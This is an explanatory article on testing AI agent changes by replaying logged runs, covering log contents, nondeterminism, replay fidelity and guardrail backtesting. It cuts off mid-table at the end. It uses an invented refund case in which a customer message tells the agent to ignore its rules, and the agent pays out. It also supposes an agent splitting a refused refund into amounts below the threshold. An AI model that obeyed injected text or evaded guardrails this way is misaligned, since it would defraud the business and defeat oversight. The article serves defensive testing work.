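# Replaying an AI agent's past decisions to test a change before deployment

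## What it means to replay an agent's decisions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record or making a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. Companies often change their agents, for example by tightening a safety check, rewording the instructions or moving to a newer model. Replay is a way to test such a change before it reaches users. The company takes records of the agent's past work, runs some part of the agent again with the change in place, and compares the result with the records.

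Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AGENT-RISK* why a company would start from its records. It already has them, whereas a live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed, and new tests cost money and may not resemble real use. But the records describe the old system, so the more a change alters what the agent does, the less the company can learn about the change from them.

### The agent loop and its log

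An agent works in a loop. According to *Running agents*, a page in the documentation for OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, the software calls the model, inspects its output, executes any tool calls in that output, and repeats until the run reaches a stopping point. A run is one complete episode, from the task to the last action. A tool call is a structured request, for instance to refund a given order by a given amount. Before each decision, the model reads its context, which contains the standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and every message, call and result so far. The software adds each new tool result to the context, so every decision after the first depends on the results of earlier ones.

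Many teams use a guardrail, a rule or classifier that checks a proposed action before the tool runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. In the customer-support example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the model can propose cancelling an order, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the cancellation, then resumes from its saved state. Some guardrails end the run when they block an action. Others let the agent try something else, which makes their effects much harder to work out from old records.

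The log is the stored record of a run. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, the toolkit by default records model calls, tool calls, guardrails and handoffs from one agent to another. A log meant for replay should hold the model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls with their results, the guardrail's verdicts and, if the team keeps them, outcomes, such as whether the company really owed the refund. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run compactly as

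τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here s₀ is the starting context, aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the tool result, and y is the outcome's score, between 0 and 1. The model draws each action at random from a distribution that depends on sₖ, the exact context at that step, so two runs from the same starting context can differ even when nothing has been changed.

A log can also be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined public records of agents on TAU-bench, a benchmark that includes simulated airline customer service. To score a run, the grading program executes the correct actions through the same function the agent uses, which records them in the same list as the agent's own actions. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the full correct sequence.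 A team that replayed those records would be testing its change on decisions the agent never made, so each log entry needs to identify what wrote it.

### A refund run, and three changes to test

In the example below, a customer-support agent can issue refunds. Its prompt includes the shop's policy of refunding orders only within 30 days of delivery. Its guardrail sends any refund above $500 to a person and allows everything else. The run is invented but follows the outline of an example in Shah's paper.

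1. Look up the order. The agent requests order 7315, and the order system returns a coffee machine, price $240, delivered 52 days ago.
2. Read the message. The agent opens the customer's message, which complains of a scratch and ends with a line telling the agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund.
3. Issue the refund. The agent proposes to refund $240. The guardrail allows it, and the payment system confirms the transfer.
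4. Write to the customer. The agent sends a polite note to say that the money is on its way.

The agent sends the money at step 3, but the text that led to it entered the context at step 2. As Shah points out, the step that executes a harmful action is usually not the one where things went wrong. The team could therefore intervene at several places, and it may want to try any of three changes.

The team could change the guardrail's rule, for example by lowering the approval threshold from $500 to $100. It would then check whether the new rule would have caught step 3 in this run, and how many legitimate refunds the rule would have delayed across the whole log.

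If an agent proposed a refund, a team could replay that decision with a changed context, for instance by adding a sentence to the prompt that text inside a customer's message is never an instruction. The replay would test whether the model still proposes the refund when the rest of its input is the same. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a test of this kind for a system of trading agents. The test runs recorded inputs through the old and new prompts, keeping the rest of the input fixed. It then compares the structure of the outputs, meaning which holdings the agent added, dropped or resized, and ignores the wording of the agent's explanations.

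The team could instead replace the model. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the tool results from an old investigation and checking, step by step, whether it makes the same observation and inference and reaches the same verdict. This takes few resources and uses real test cases, but it assumes that the old results still fit the new model's requests. If the new model requests the customer's refund history at step 1, the log has no result for that request.

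A new threshold doesn't affect the run until it changes the guardrail's verdict, which here happens at step 3. A new prompt or model can alter any step, including the two harmless lookups at the start. The first deviation is the first step where the changed system would do something different from what the log contains. What replay can establish depends largely on how early that step comes.

### Four kinds of re-run

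People use "replay" for several different operations, which are easiest to tell apart by which parts run live and which come from the log. A run depends on outside answers whenever the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses which component acts next (a routing decision). *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) calls each of these points a boundary. The part of a run before the decision under test is the prefix.

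| Kind of re-run | What runs live | What comes from the log | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | The agent's own code between boundaries | Every model reply, tool result and routing decision | The same four steps, with no model call and no payment |
| Verdict replay | The changed guardrail, alone | The proposed actions and whatever else the guardrail reads | The $100 rule checks the four recorded calls |
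| Cut-point replay | Chosen boundaries, with new code | All the other boundaries | A rewritten refund tool receives the recorded $240 request, in a test environment |
| Branch run | Everything after the prefix, in a rebuilt environment | The prefix | A new model takes over after step 2 and works to the end |

Full replay takes even the model's replies from the log, because asking the model again would not produce the same ones. Companies that host models keep changing them, and *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) treats rerunning an old prompt a month later as a new experiment. Because the replies are fixed, full replay cannot test a prompt or a model. If the team edits the prompt and replays the refund run in full, it gets the recorded reply whatever the prompt now says, and the two runs match perfectly.

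A branch run produces a real continuation only if it starts from the right state. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which rebuilds a run up to a chosen step and leaves the rest live, gives two conditions for this. The agent's own code must behave the same way when it receives the same recorded answers, and the team must reset, isolate or restore any outside state that matters. For the refund agent, this means a copy of the order system as it stood after step 2, with the $240 still unpaid. A saved copy of the environment at one step is called a snapshot.

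In resampling, the one-step case, the team gives the model the recorded prefix and asks it to make one decision again, without executing any tool. The team might sample step 3 a hundred times under the old prompt and a hundred times under the new one, then compare how often the model chooses a refund. One sample from each prompt would not be enough, because an agent's decisions vary even when nothing has changed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compares repeated runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. One agent worked through 50 data-handling cases three times each. It gave the same final decision all three times in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one had also called the tool that escalates a problem to a person. Whether a replay matches the original therefore depends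 on what the team compares, such as final decisions or tool calls.

The name a product gives a replay mode may not show what the mode actually runs. NovaFabric, the open-source recorder that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes, has five replay modes, three of which only inspect or score the record without executing anything. A fourth, "mocked" replay, runs the recorded command again with stored answers. When *NovaFabric* (2026), an evaluation of an earlier release, tested that mode on ten recorded scenarios, no replay attempted a live model call, but only two ran to completion because the software substituted the model's replies and left the tools connected. In one check, the replayed program received its stored model reply and at the same moment tried to open a real network connection to the machine named in the record. With the refund agent, such a replay could have paid the customer a second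 time. The later release also serves recorded results for supported tools and by default aborts when a call has no match in the record.

### Two origins

Replay of agents draws on two older practices. Programmers have long used record-and-replay debuggers to catch failures that they can't reproduce on demand. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes one of these, rr, which began as a tool for developers at Mozilla. It records every input to a program and every source of chance inside it, then runs the program again with the recorded values. During replay the program opens no files. Instead, rr writes the recorded effects of each request to the operating system straight into the program's memory, much as a full replay of an agent returns a stored tool result. The other practice comes from recommendation systems. In *Unbiased Offline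 Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) scored new ways of choosing news stories on records of past visits to Yahoo's front page. They used only the visits where the new method picked the story that the visitor had actually seen.

A debugger reproduces what an unchanged program did, while offline evaluation estimates how a changed system would have performed. Agent teams want both, often from the same log, which makes it easy to mistake one result for the other.

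### Three questions

The team can find out what happened by reading the log or stepping through a full replay. Here, the guardrail allowed the $240 refund because it was below $500. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives a strict test for this kind of replay, which should reach an identical final state when it starts from the same saved state and applies the same accepted events. The model doesn't need to produce the same words again, because the recorded events already establish what happened.

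Verdict replay and resampling show what the changed system would do in the same recorded situation. The situation stays exactly as logged, and only the response can vary. At step 3, for example, the $100 rule sends the refund for approval, which we can determine without guessing how the agent or the customer would react. Cut-point replay shows the same thing for a rewritten tool or routing step, and if later boundaries also run live, it shows some of what would happen next.

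Suppose the new rule belongs to a retry guardrail that refuses the $240 refund. The agent might then apologise and close the case, or it might issue three refunds of $80, each below the new threshold. The log doesn't show which, because the agent met no refusal under the old rule. Step 4 of the log, the note saying that the money is on its way, followed a refund that the new rule would have refused. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) points out that an agent's action determines what it observes next, so an evaluator who changes one action and keeps the rest of the log is treating a closed loop as an open one. To find out what follows, the evaluator has to run the agent from the changed action. The paper does this with branch runs, and pairs each of them with a control branch, which starts from the same prefix with nothing changed and so measures how far runs drift apart by chance.

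*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which draws on work on ad placement in the Bing search engine, gives a condition that separates the last two questions. Replaying old data is enough when the evaluator knows every dependency on every causal path between what was changed and what is measured. Testing a new image classifier on old labelled pictures meets this condition because the pictures do not depend on the classifier's answers. The guardrail's verdict at step 3 also meets it, since only the guardrail's own code lies between the new threshold and the verdict. The amount of money the shop has lost by the end of the run does not meet it, because that amount depends on how the model reacts to a refusal, which the evaluator does not know.

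Even a perfect answer to the third question describes only the past. Bottou and colleagues distinguish how a system would have performed on the collected data from how it will perform after the change, and they allow estimates of past performance to assume that users do not react. The refund agent's customers may well react. If word spreads that refunds under $100 go through without human review, next month's requests will not resemble the ones in the log.

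## What must be recorded, and how closely a replay must match

To try a new prompt on the $240 refund, the team has to give the model everything it read just before it proposed the payment. For a branch run, the team must also restore the systems around the model to their state at that point. A log that lets an engineer read a run afterwards may contain much less.

### What the log has to hold

| State at a step | What to save | What can go wrong without it in the refund run |
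|---|---|---|
| Rendered prompt and history | The full text that went to the model | Nobody can tell which wording of the refund policy the model read |
| Tool schemas | The description of each tool and its arguments | A newer refund tool asks for a reason code, so the model reads a different input |
| Model version and sampling settings | The model name requested, the name returned, and the settings actually sent | A different model answers under the old name |
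| Tool calls and results | Arguments, replies, errors and retries, linked to one another | A full replay has nothing to return for the order lookup |
| Clock | The time that the agent and its tools read | An order 20 days old at the time now looks 35 days old, and a proper refund seems to break the policy |
| Random generators | The seed and the current position in the sequence | A simulated payment failure hits a different call |
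| Credentials | Which account and login each call used, without the secret itself | The replay uses a login that an earlier step cancelled |
| Files and database rows | A snapshot, or the starting state plus every later change | The order already shows as refunded |

The software usually assembles the model's context for each call, so the log should keep the assembled text. The template and the customer's details won't reproduce that text if someone has since edited the template.

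*The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on chance in agents' behaviour, recommends logging both the model's output and the parsed action, meaning the software's reading of that output. Khatchadourian's financial tests show why both are needed, because the software filled in the last decision on the task's list when it could not find a permitted one in the model's answer. For the data-handling task, the last decision was "quarantine". All three runs of the case described earlier also produced "quarantine", and nobody can tell from the logs whether the model chose it or the software filled it in.

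A model's name may not identify the exact version that ran. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) called each of several hosted models 200 times and recorded both the name requested and the name returned. In one case both were "mistral-large-latest", which doesn't identify a fixed version. The paper lists the providers' default sampling settings as unknown because the providers don't disclose them.

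A log may record a setting that didn't apply. For example, some reasoning models don't accept a temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its likeliest next word. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which set language models a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's own interface rejects requests that give these models a temperature, but the same requests succeed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. A log of a successful request would show a temperature that the model may never have used. Khatchadourian found that the logs for Anthropic's models recorded a temperature of zero, although the software had sent no temperature.

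Some of the state that a branch run needs can't be restored. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work. At each decision, the system saves the model's context and the state of the agent's working directory. It can restore deleted files and remove new ones, but it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It reads the earlier steps from the log, so it doesn't repeat those calls. The refund team would need a test copy of the payment system, because restoring a snapshot can't reverse a payment. Chawla and Koul also warn that their replay is unfaithful when a tool reads a clock or database that isn't included in its recorded input.

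A logged seed is not enough to reproduce random numbers from the middle of a run, because the program has already used part of the sequence that the seed generates. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and continued from each with a fixed script, so that no model could add variation. Then they restored byte-identical snapshots into programs with the correct seed. Because each restored program started the random sequence again from the beginning, the continuations differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

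Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored each state five times and compared the copies. All five matched in every state because they started from the same wrong generator position, so a team that compared its snapshots only with each other would have missed the problem. Saving the generator's position removed every difference from the live run, and so did rebuilding the state by re-executing the recorded prefix. The script retried failed calls until they worked, so the final grade was the same in every condition, and comparing grades would also have missed the problem.

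A log can store version identifiers for the remaining software. *PACE* (2026), which describes a system for restricting what agents may do with their tools, lists several, including identifiers for the code, the software container, the model revision and the guardrail's settings. Its replay reads the model's recorded outputs and succeeds only if every deterministic field matches. If someone calls the model again, the result is recorded as a non-deterministic replication.

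### What redaction and deletion remove

A log this complete holds customers' names, addresses and logins, which companies have good reason to strip out. Chawla and Koul's tool removes secrets and fast-changing fields before it stores anything. But if the refund team blanks out the customer's message, it also removes the line telling the agent to ignore its rules, and the resampled decision may look safer than the original. Replacing real names with realistic invented ones keeps the text usable, but the model still reads a different input from the one it first answered.

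Redaction can also hide how values relate to one another. If the team replaces every login token with the same placeholder, nobody can tell whether two calls used the same login. Giving each distinct token its own placeholder preserves that information without exposing the token.

Some logs keep only a hash, a short code computed from the content. Khatchadourian notes that a hash can show that a tool result changed, but explaining the change requires the result itself. The financial study's own logs had a worse gap. In the cases that most needed explaining, where decisions varied between trials, the software had rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool outputs.

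Deletion schedules remove whole runs, and the missing runs may not be a random sample. If a company keeps logs for 30 days and a customer disputes a payment after 60, the log of that run is already gone. The company therefore can't replay the runs whose outcomes take longest to appear.

### Why the same input can give a different output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a score for every token that could come next. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score. So if the log is complete and the model receives exactly the same text as before, it should in principle always produce the same output.

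In practice the scores themselves vary slightly. They come from adding long lists of numbers, and a computer rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions affects the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the same request can produce different outputs mainly because batch sizes vary. A batch is the group of users' requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its additions differently for large and small batches, so a request's token scores change slightly depending on how busy the server is. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and the model then continues a different text. The paper mostly rejects the common explanation that the parallel parts of a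 graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, because a processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same answer each time.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company rewrote the affected operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of this method, versus 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the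 same work, for the model-serving program SGLang. A company that rents a model from a provider can't make this change itself.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, had already measured the effect by running five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs. Much of the variation in wording did not affect the answers, though. When asked to pick the funniest alteration of a band name or film title, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 95.2% of the questions, but there was no question on which all ten responses matched word for word.

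Newer models' responses still vary, some much more than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on prompts that get round a model's safety training, tested this by sending each prompt ten times at temperature zero. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

One early difference in an agent's run can change everything after it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, using three models and two agent programs. For one model, setting the temperature to zero delayed divergence but did not prevent it. Two runs of the same task typically diverged at the 56th token, compared with the 5th at the model's usual temperature. In one pair of temperature-zero runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let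 me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Running a model in-house, one request at a time, removes the effect of other users' traffic but doesn't guarantee an exact replay. Shah reports that a local model with a fixed seed does replay exactly under these conditions, and Atil and colleagues got deterministic results from a local model once they left out the usual speed optimisations. However, *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared pairs of runs that gave local models identical prompts at temperature zero, and the raw output matched in only 100 of 180 pairs. But when the researchers repeated one set of 80 runs, every run came out exactly as before. They suggest that the output may depend on where a prompt falls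 in the sequence of work.

A team that calls the model again can at least measure how often the new action matches the recorded one. Shah's tool reports this as an action-match rate, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the paper gives no figure for it.

### Levels of match

Replay fidelity is how closely a replay matches the original run in specified respects. For the refund agent, the team could compare the final decisions, the tools the agent called, the sequence of those calls, the exact text, or the final state of the order database.

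Khatchadourian measures three of these levels across 2,957 runs. In one task, an agent decides whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate a suspicious transaction. In the other, the data-handling task, it decides whether to fix, escalate or quarantine a faulty record. Each task has 50 invented cases, though two of the set-ups covered fewer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which every trial agreed, to the nearest whole number.

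| Task and model | Cases | Trials per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious transactions** | | | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50 | 8 | 86 | 100 | 92 |
| Gemini Flash | 50 | 3 | 68 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemini Pro | 44 | 3 | 68 | 59 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 3 | 82 | 100 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50 | 3 | 72 | 98 | 44 |
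| **Faulty data** | | | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50 | 8 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50 | 8 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Gemini Flash | 50 | 3 | 94 | 76 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 3 | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25 | 3 | 64 | 36 | 20 |

Matching the order of tool calls is a stricter test than matching the set of tools, because two runs that call the same tools in the same order must also have called the same set. On suspicious transactions, Claude Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools every time in all 50 cases but kept the same order in only 22. Decisions fall outside this ranking, since the decision can change even when the order of tools doesn't, as happened in three cases with GPT-OSS. A twelfth set-up, Granite 3.3, scored 100% at every level on suspicious transactions because it never called a tool.

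The table can't be used to rank the models, partly because the number of trials differs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, the chance that k independent trials all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three trials and about 43% for eight. The models are also old.

Tool names don't show what the agent asked each tool to do. A refund of $24 and a refund of $240 look identical at every level in the table except, perhaps, the decision. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the full contents of the orders that agents placed in a simulated hospital records system. They ran each of 50 tasks five times with every input fixed. At temperature 0.7, a small Llama model placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, the differences affected clinical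 content, such as a recorded value or a dose. The benchmark still failed every run in 22 of the 43 tasks, so its verdicts did not reflect the differences between those runs.

To compare orders, Bellibatlu and colleagues had to decide when two count as the same. For clinical content, they ignored timestamps and the readable label that accompanies each medical code. If they had counted the labels, they would have found differences in clinical content in three of their four set-ups instead of one.

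Comparing end states works only if the environment carries out the agent's actions. This hospital benchmark returns a success message for each order but never sends the order to the records server. Across 1,000 runs, the agents submitted 189 requests for services and the server stored none of them, so every run had the same end state.

### Seventy-one failed runs, replayed

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) varied the replay method and what was compared, while keeping the runs fixed. The runs took place in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for messaging, email, music and payments. An agent completes tasks there by writing short pieces of code, and automatic tests check the result. Liu and Lu replayed all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 by a GPT-4o agent.

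Liu and Lu ran each agent's archived code, unchanged, in a fresh copy of AppWorld, without calling a model. They used two set-ups. The first used the archive's declared settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, including a random seed of 123. The second also reset the random generator to 123 before every interaction. They replayed each run twice in each set-up, for a total of 284 attempts. Under the strictest rule, they counted a run as reproduced only if the printed output, database changes and test results all matched the archive in both attempts.

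| What had to match | Runs admitted under declared settings | Runs admitted with the generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The set-ups differ by 26 runs on the first line, 4 on the second and none on the third. One run did not finish within its time limit, so its end state is unknown in both columns.

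Most of the gap came from login tokens. In 25 of the runs that the declared settings failed to reproduce, the first difference was the expiry time in a printed token. When Liu and Lu let the rest of the archived code run anyway, 24 of the 25 reached the archived database state and test results, and the other was the run that never finished. Those 24 shouldn't be counted as failed reconstructions, but ignoring the printed difference in a live replay would be risky, because a model that reads a different expiry time might act on it.

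The remaining four runs printed the right text but left different data. Liu and Lu found that the rows themselves differed in the phone app's tables, which hold users and text messages, so the mismatch was not just a difference in how the files recorded the same changes. The tests still gave the archived result because they check only what the task required.

The timing of the export also matters, because running AppWorld's tests can redirect the program's database references. An export made afterwards in the obvious way can then read a different database from the one the agent changed. Liu and Lu saved the database changes before running the tests. Exporting them afterwards in this way would have lowered the strict counts from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58.

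#### The same call and reply, with different rows

One run with 65 interactions and 20 logins passed the strict comparison in both set-ups, and its database rows matched too. Liu and Lu then added a call at the end of each replay to request a password reset code for the same email address. Both replays received the same successful reply, but their database rows then differed, including in the reset-code fields.

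The random generator had reached a different position in each set-up, and none of the comparisons had checked its position. When Liu and Lu gave the generator the same seed just before the extra call, the rows matched. Either reset code would work, so the difference may be harmless, but it would matter if the next recorded step entered the old code.

#### The login token

The same run contained a difference that affected what the agent was allowed to do. AppWorld gives each login a signed token with a random expiry time. With the clock fixed and the random number generator reset before every interaction, the logins all produced the same token. Under the declared settings, they produced 20 different tokens. The archived code printed only the first token, so the output matched in both set-ups.

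Liu and Lu wrote a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first token to read and change a playlist. Under the declared settings, the first token still worked and the program added an entry to the playlist. With the resets, the latest token was the same as the first, so logging out cancelled it and the app refused both requests. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens outside the database, so comparing databases didn't reveal the difference either.

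To check the cause, they made the latest token equal to the first in both set-ups, and the app rejected the requests in both. When they made the tokens different, the app accepted the requests in both, but they completed only one of the two planned pairs for this second check.

This run had matched on printed output, database changes, test results and every table row, yet a short program produced opposite results from its two replays. A claim that a replay matched is therefore meaningful only if it specifies what was compared and when.

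The counts apply to a narrow setting, because all the runs come from one old version of AppWorld, one agent program and one GPT-4o model from 2024. The study used archived code and no live model, so it can't show how an agent would respond to a changed reply. The reset-code and token results come from a single run that Liu and Lu chose because it was informative. A smaller check on 12 runs from another tool-use benchmark found no differences. Liu and Lu also didn't measure whether an imperfect replay would have led anyone to a wrong conclusion about a fix.

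### How close a match a test needs

The $100 rule depends on the amount of a proposed refund, so verdict replay needs an accurate amount but doesn't need the random generator. Resampling the refund decision needs the exact context but no working payment system. A branch run may need everything a log can hold, because the model could call any tool next.

According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, how closely a replay must match depends on the conclusion the team wants to draw. If the team wants to follow one run and trace each difference to the change being tested, a replay with nothing changed must first reproduce that run step by step. If it wants to know only how often the agent pays out, individual replays may vary, as long as unchanged replays and live runs pay out at about the same rate, within a margin set in advance. In both cases they ask for a measured rate of agreement. The refund team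 might report that 47 of 50 unchanged replays proposed the same tool with the same amount and left the same rows in the order database, and that it did not compare the wording of the final note.

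## Running a changed guardrail or tool on recorded actions

Verdict replay runs the changed guardrail on its own, so no money moves during the test. It works only if the check is separate from the refund tool. If the check is part of the tool's code, the team has to run the tool, which requires cut-point replay.

### Verdict replay, step by step

The team first loads the recorded actions along with everything else the guardrail reads. The $100 rule needs only the amount of each refund, but other rules depend on who the user is or what the agent did earlier. According to CapFence's *Replay Engine Model*, part of the documentation for a guardrail tool, replay can't recover a field missing from the log. Replay may still run without an error when a field is missing. The replay function in ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* treats missing user details as blank, so if the log didn't record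 that a user was a manager, the function would check that user's refunds as if they had no role.

Before trying the new rule, the team should run the old one on the same records. If its verdicts differ from those in the log, something other than the rule has changed. Waldrep's *Capture and Replay* gives an example from Pipelock, a program that checks agents' network traffic. One of its checks looks up the network address behind a website's name. If that address has changed since the recording, the same rule can give a different verdict. Pipelock therefore either reuses the recorded address or skips the check and reports that it couldn't be replayed.

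The team then runs the new rule on the calls in their recorded order. Order matters for any rule that keeps a running total, such as a limit of $500 in refunds per customer per day. Both ai-tool-guard and Pipelock process calls one after another for this reason. But if the new rule blocks a customer's first refund, the total is lower than in the log, and the team has to decide which total to use for the second refund. The team can judge every call against the recorded history or stop at the first changed verdict in each run. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) used both methods to replay recorded calls under loosened rules.

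Next, the team pairs the old and new verdicts for each call and sorts the changes.

| Old verdict | New verdict: allow | New verdict: send for approval | New verdict: block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Unchanged | Newly sent for approval | Newly blocked |
| Send for approval | Newly allowed | Unchanged | Newly blocked |
| Block | Newly allowed | Newly sent for approval | Unchanged |

The two "newly sent for approval" cells need separate counts, because one comes from a stricter rule and the other from a looser one.

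Finally, people read the newly blocked and newly allowed actions, or a random sample from each group if there are too many. They look for legitimate actions in the first group and harmful ones in the second.

### What the tools report

ai-tool-guard's function returns a verdict for every call and the total numbers allowed, denied and sent for approval. Its documentation suggests comparing two rules by subtracting one number of denials from the other, which can hide changes. If a new rule blocks 30 calls that the old one allowed and allows 30 that the old one blocked, the difference is zero, and the sample code would label the new rule "more permissive". Comparing the individual verdicts would reveal all 60 changes.

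The function runs only the rules, not the rate limiters, approval handlers, output filters or the detectors that look for planted instructions. The refund team could use it to test a $100 threshold, but not a detector meant to catch the line in the customer's message that tells the agent to ignore its rules.

txfence's *Replay & Backtesting* describes a tool that checks blockchain transactions and reports which actions a changed rule newly rejects or newly allows. In its example, a new rule changes 18 of 1,240 recorded evaluations: 12 actions are newly rejected, 3 are newly allowed, and 3 are still rejected but for a different reason. A team can also have txfence fail an automated test whenever the new rule rejects something that the old rule allowed. The documentation describes no similar option for newly allowed actions, so a rule that had become too loose could pass the test and go unnoticed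 unless someone read the list of changes.

For each disagreement, Pipelock's report gives the old and new verdicts and a summary of the request. It leaves out the request's full contents, which a reviewer may need to judge whether the action was harmful. A team can store those separately in encrypted form. If a change produces too many disagreements to review, Waldrep suggests splitting it into smaller changes and running a separate replay for each.

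### A worked count

Suppose the refund team's new rule blocks refunds to any card other than the one used to pay for the order and raises the approval threshold from $500 to $600. The team replays 10,000 recorded refund calls, with these invented results.

| Old verdict | New verdict | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Blocked | 240 |
| Sent for approval | Allowed | 60 |
| Allowed | Allowed | 9,400 |
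| Sent for approval | Sent for approval | 300 |

Reviewers read all 240 newly blocked calls. In 12 of them, someone had taken over a customer's account and sent the refund to their own card. In the other 228, the customer had a good reason to use a different card, often that the old one had expired. The new rule would therefore have refused 19 legitimate refunds for each harmful one it stopped.

If each wrongly refused refund costs the shop $5 in staff time, the rule saves money only if the average harmful refund costs more than $95. The team could also try having the rule send refunds to staff for approval instead of blocking them, which would give staff 240 more requests to read.

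The 60 newly allowed refunds need a separate review. A person approved or refused each one at the time, so the team can check for any refused requests that the new rule would have paid automatically.

The rule would have blocked 12 harmful calls, but the shop saves the money only if the agent doesn't pay it out another way.

#### What the count leaves out

The reviewers looked only at calls whose verdict changed, but the 9,400 calls that both rules allowed may also include harmful refunds. Suppose the team reads a random sample of 300 of those calls and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of the 9,400 were harmful, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The team therefore can't confidently rule out around 90 harmful refunds, several times the number that the new rule caught.

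Some harms are too rare to appear in the log. If a certain kind of fraud occurs once in every 20,000 calls on average, a log of 10,000 calls has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it. Verdict replay would then give no evidence about whether the new rule stops that fraud.

The reviewers can also make mistakes, and even a low error rate matters when most of the calls are legitimate. If reviewers wrongly marked one legitimate refund in 40 as harmful, about 6 of the 12 would be errors.

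Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study suggesting that it is unsafe to assume an action was harmless because a person approved it, even if this would save a team work. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it acts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

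The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the study to support an automated alternative. Even so, most of the approvals in a log may come from people clicking "yes" without much thought.

### A learned classifier on recorded actions

A team can predict what a $100 threshold will block by reading it, but when the guardrail is a language model, the team has to measure its behaviour on examples. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company did this for a classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user.

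The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage reasons about it before deciding.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Actions | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
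|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
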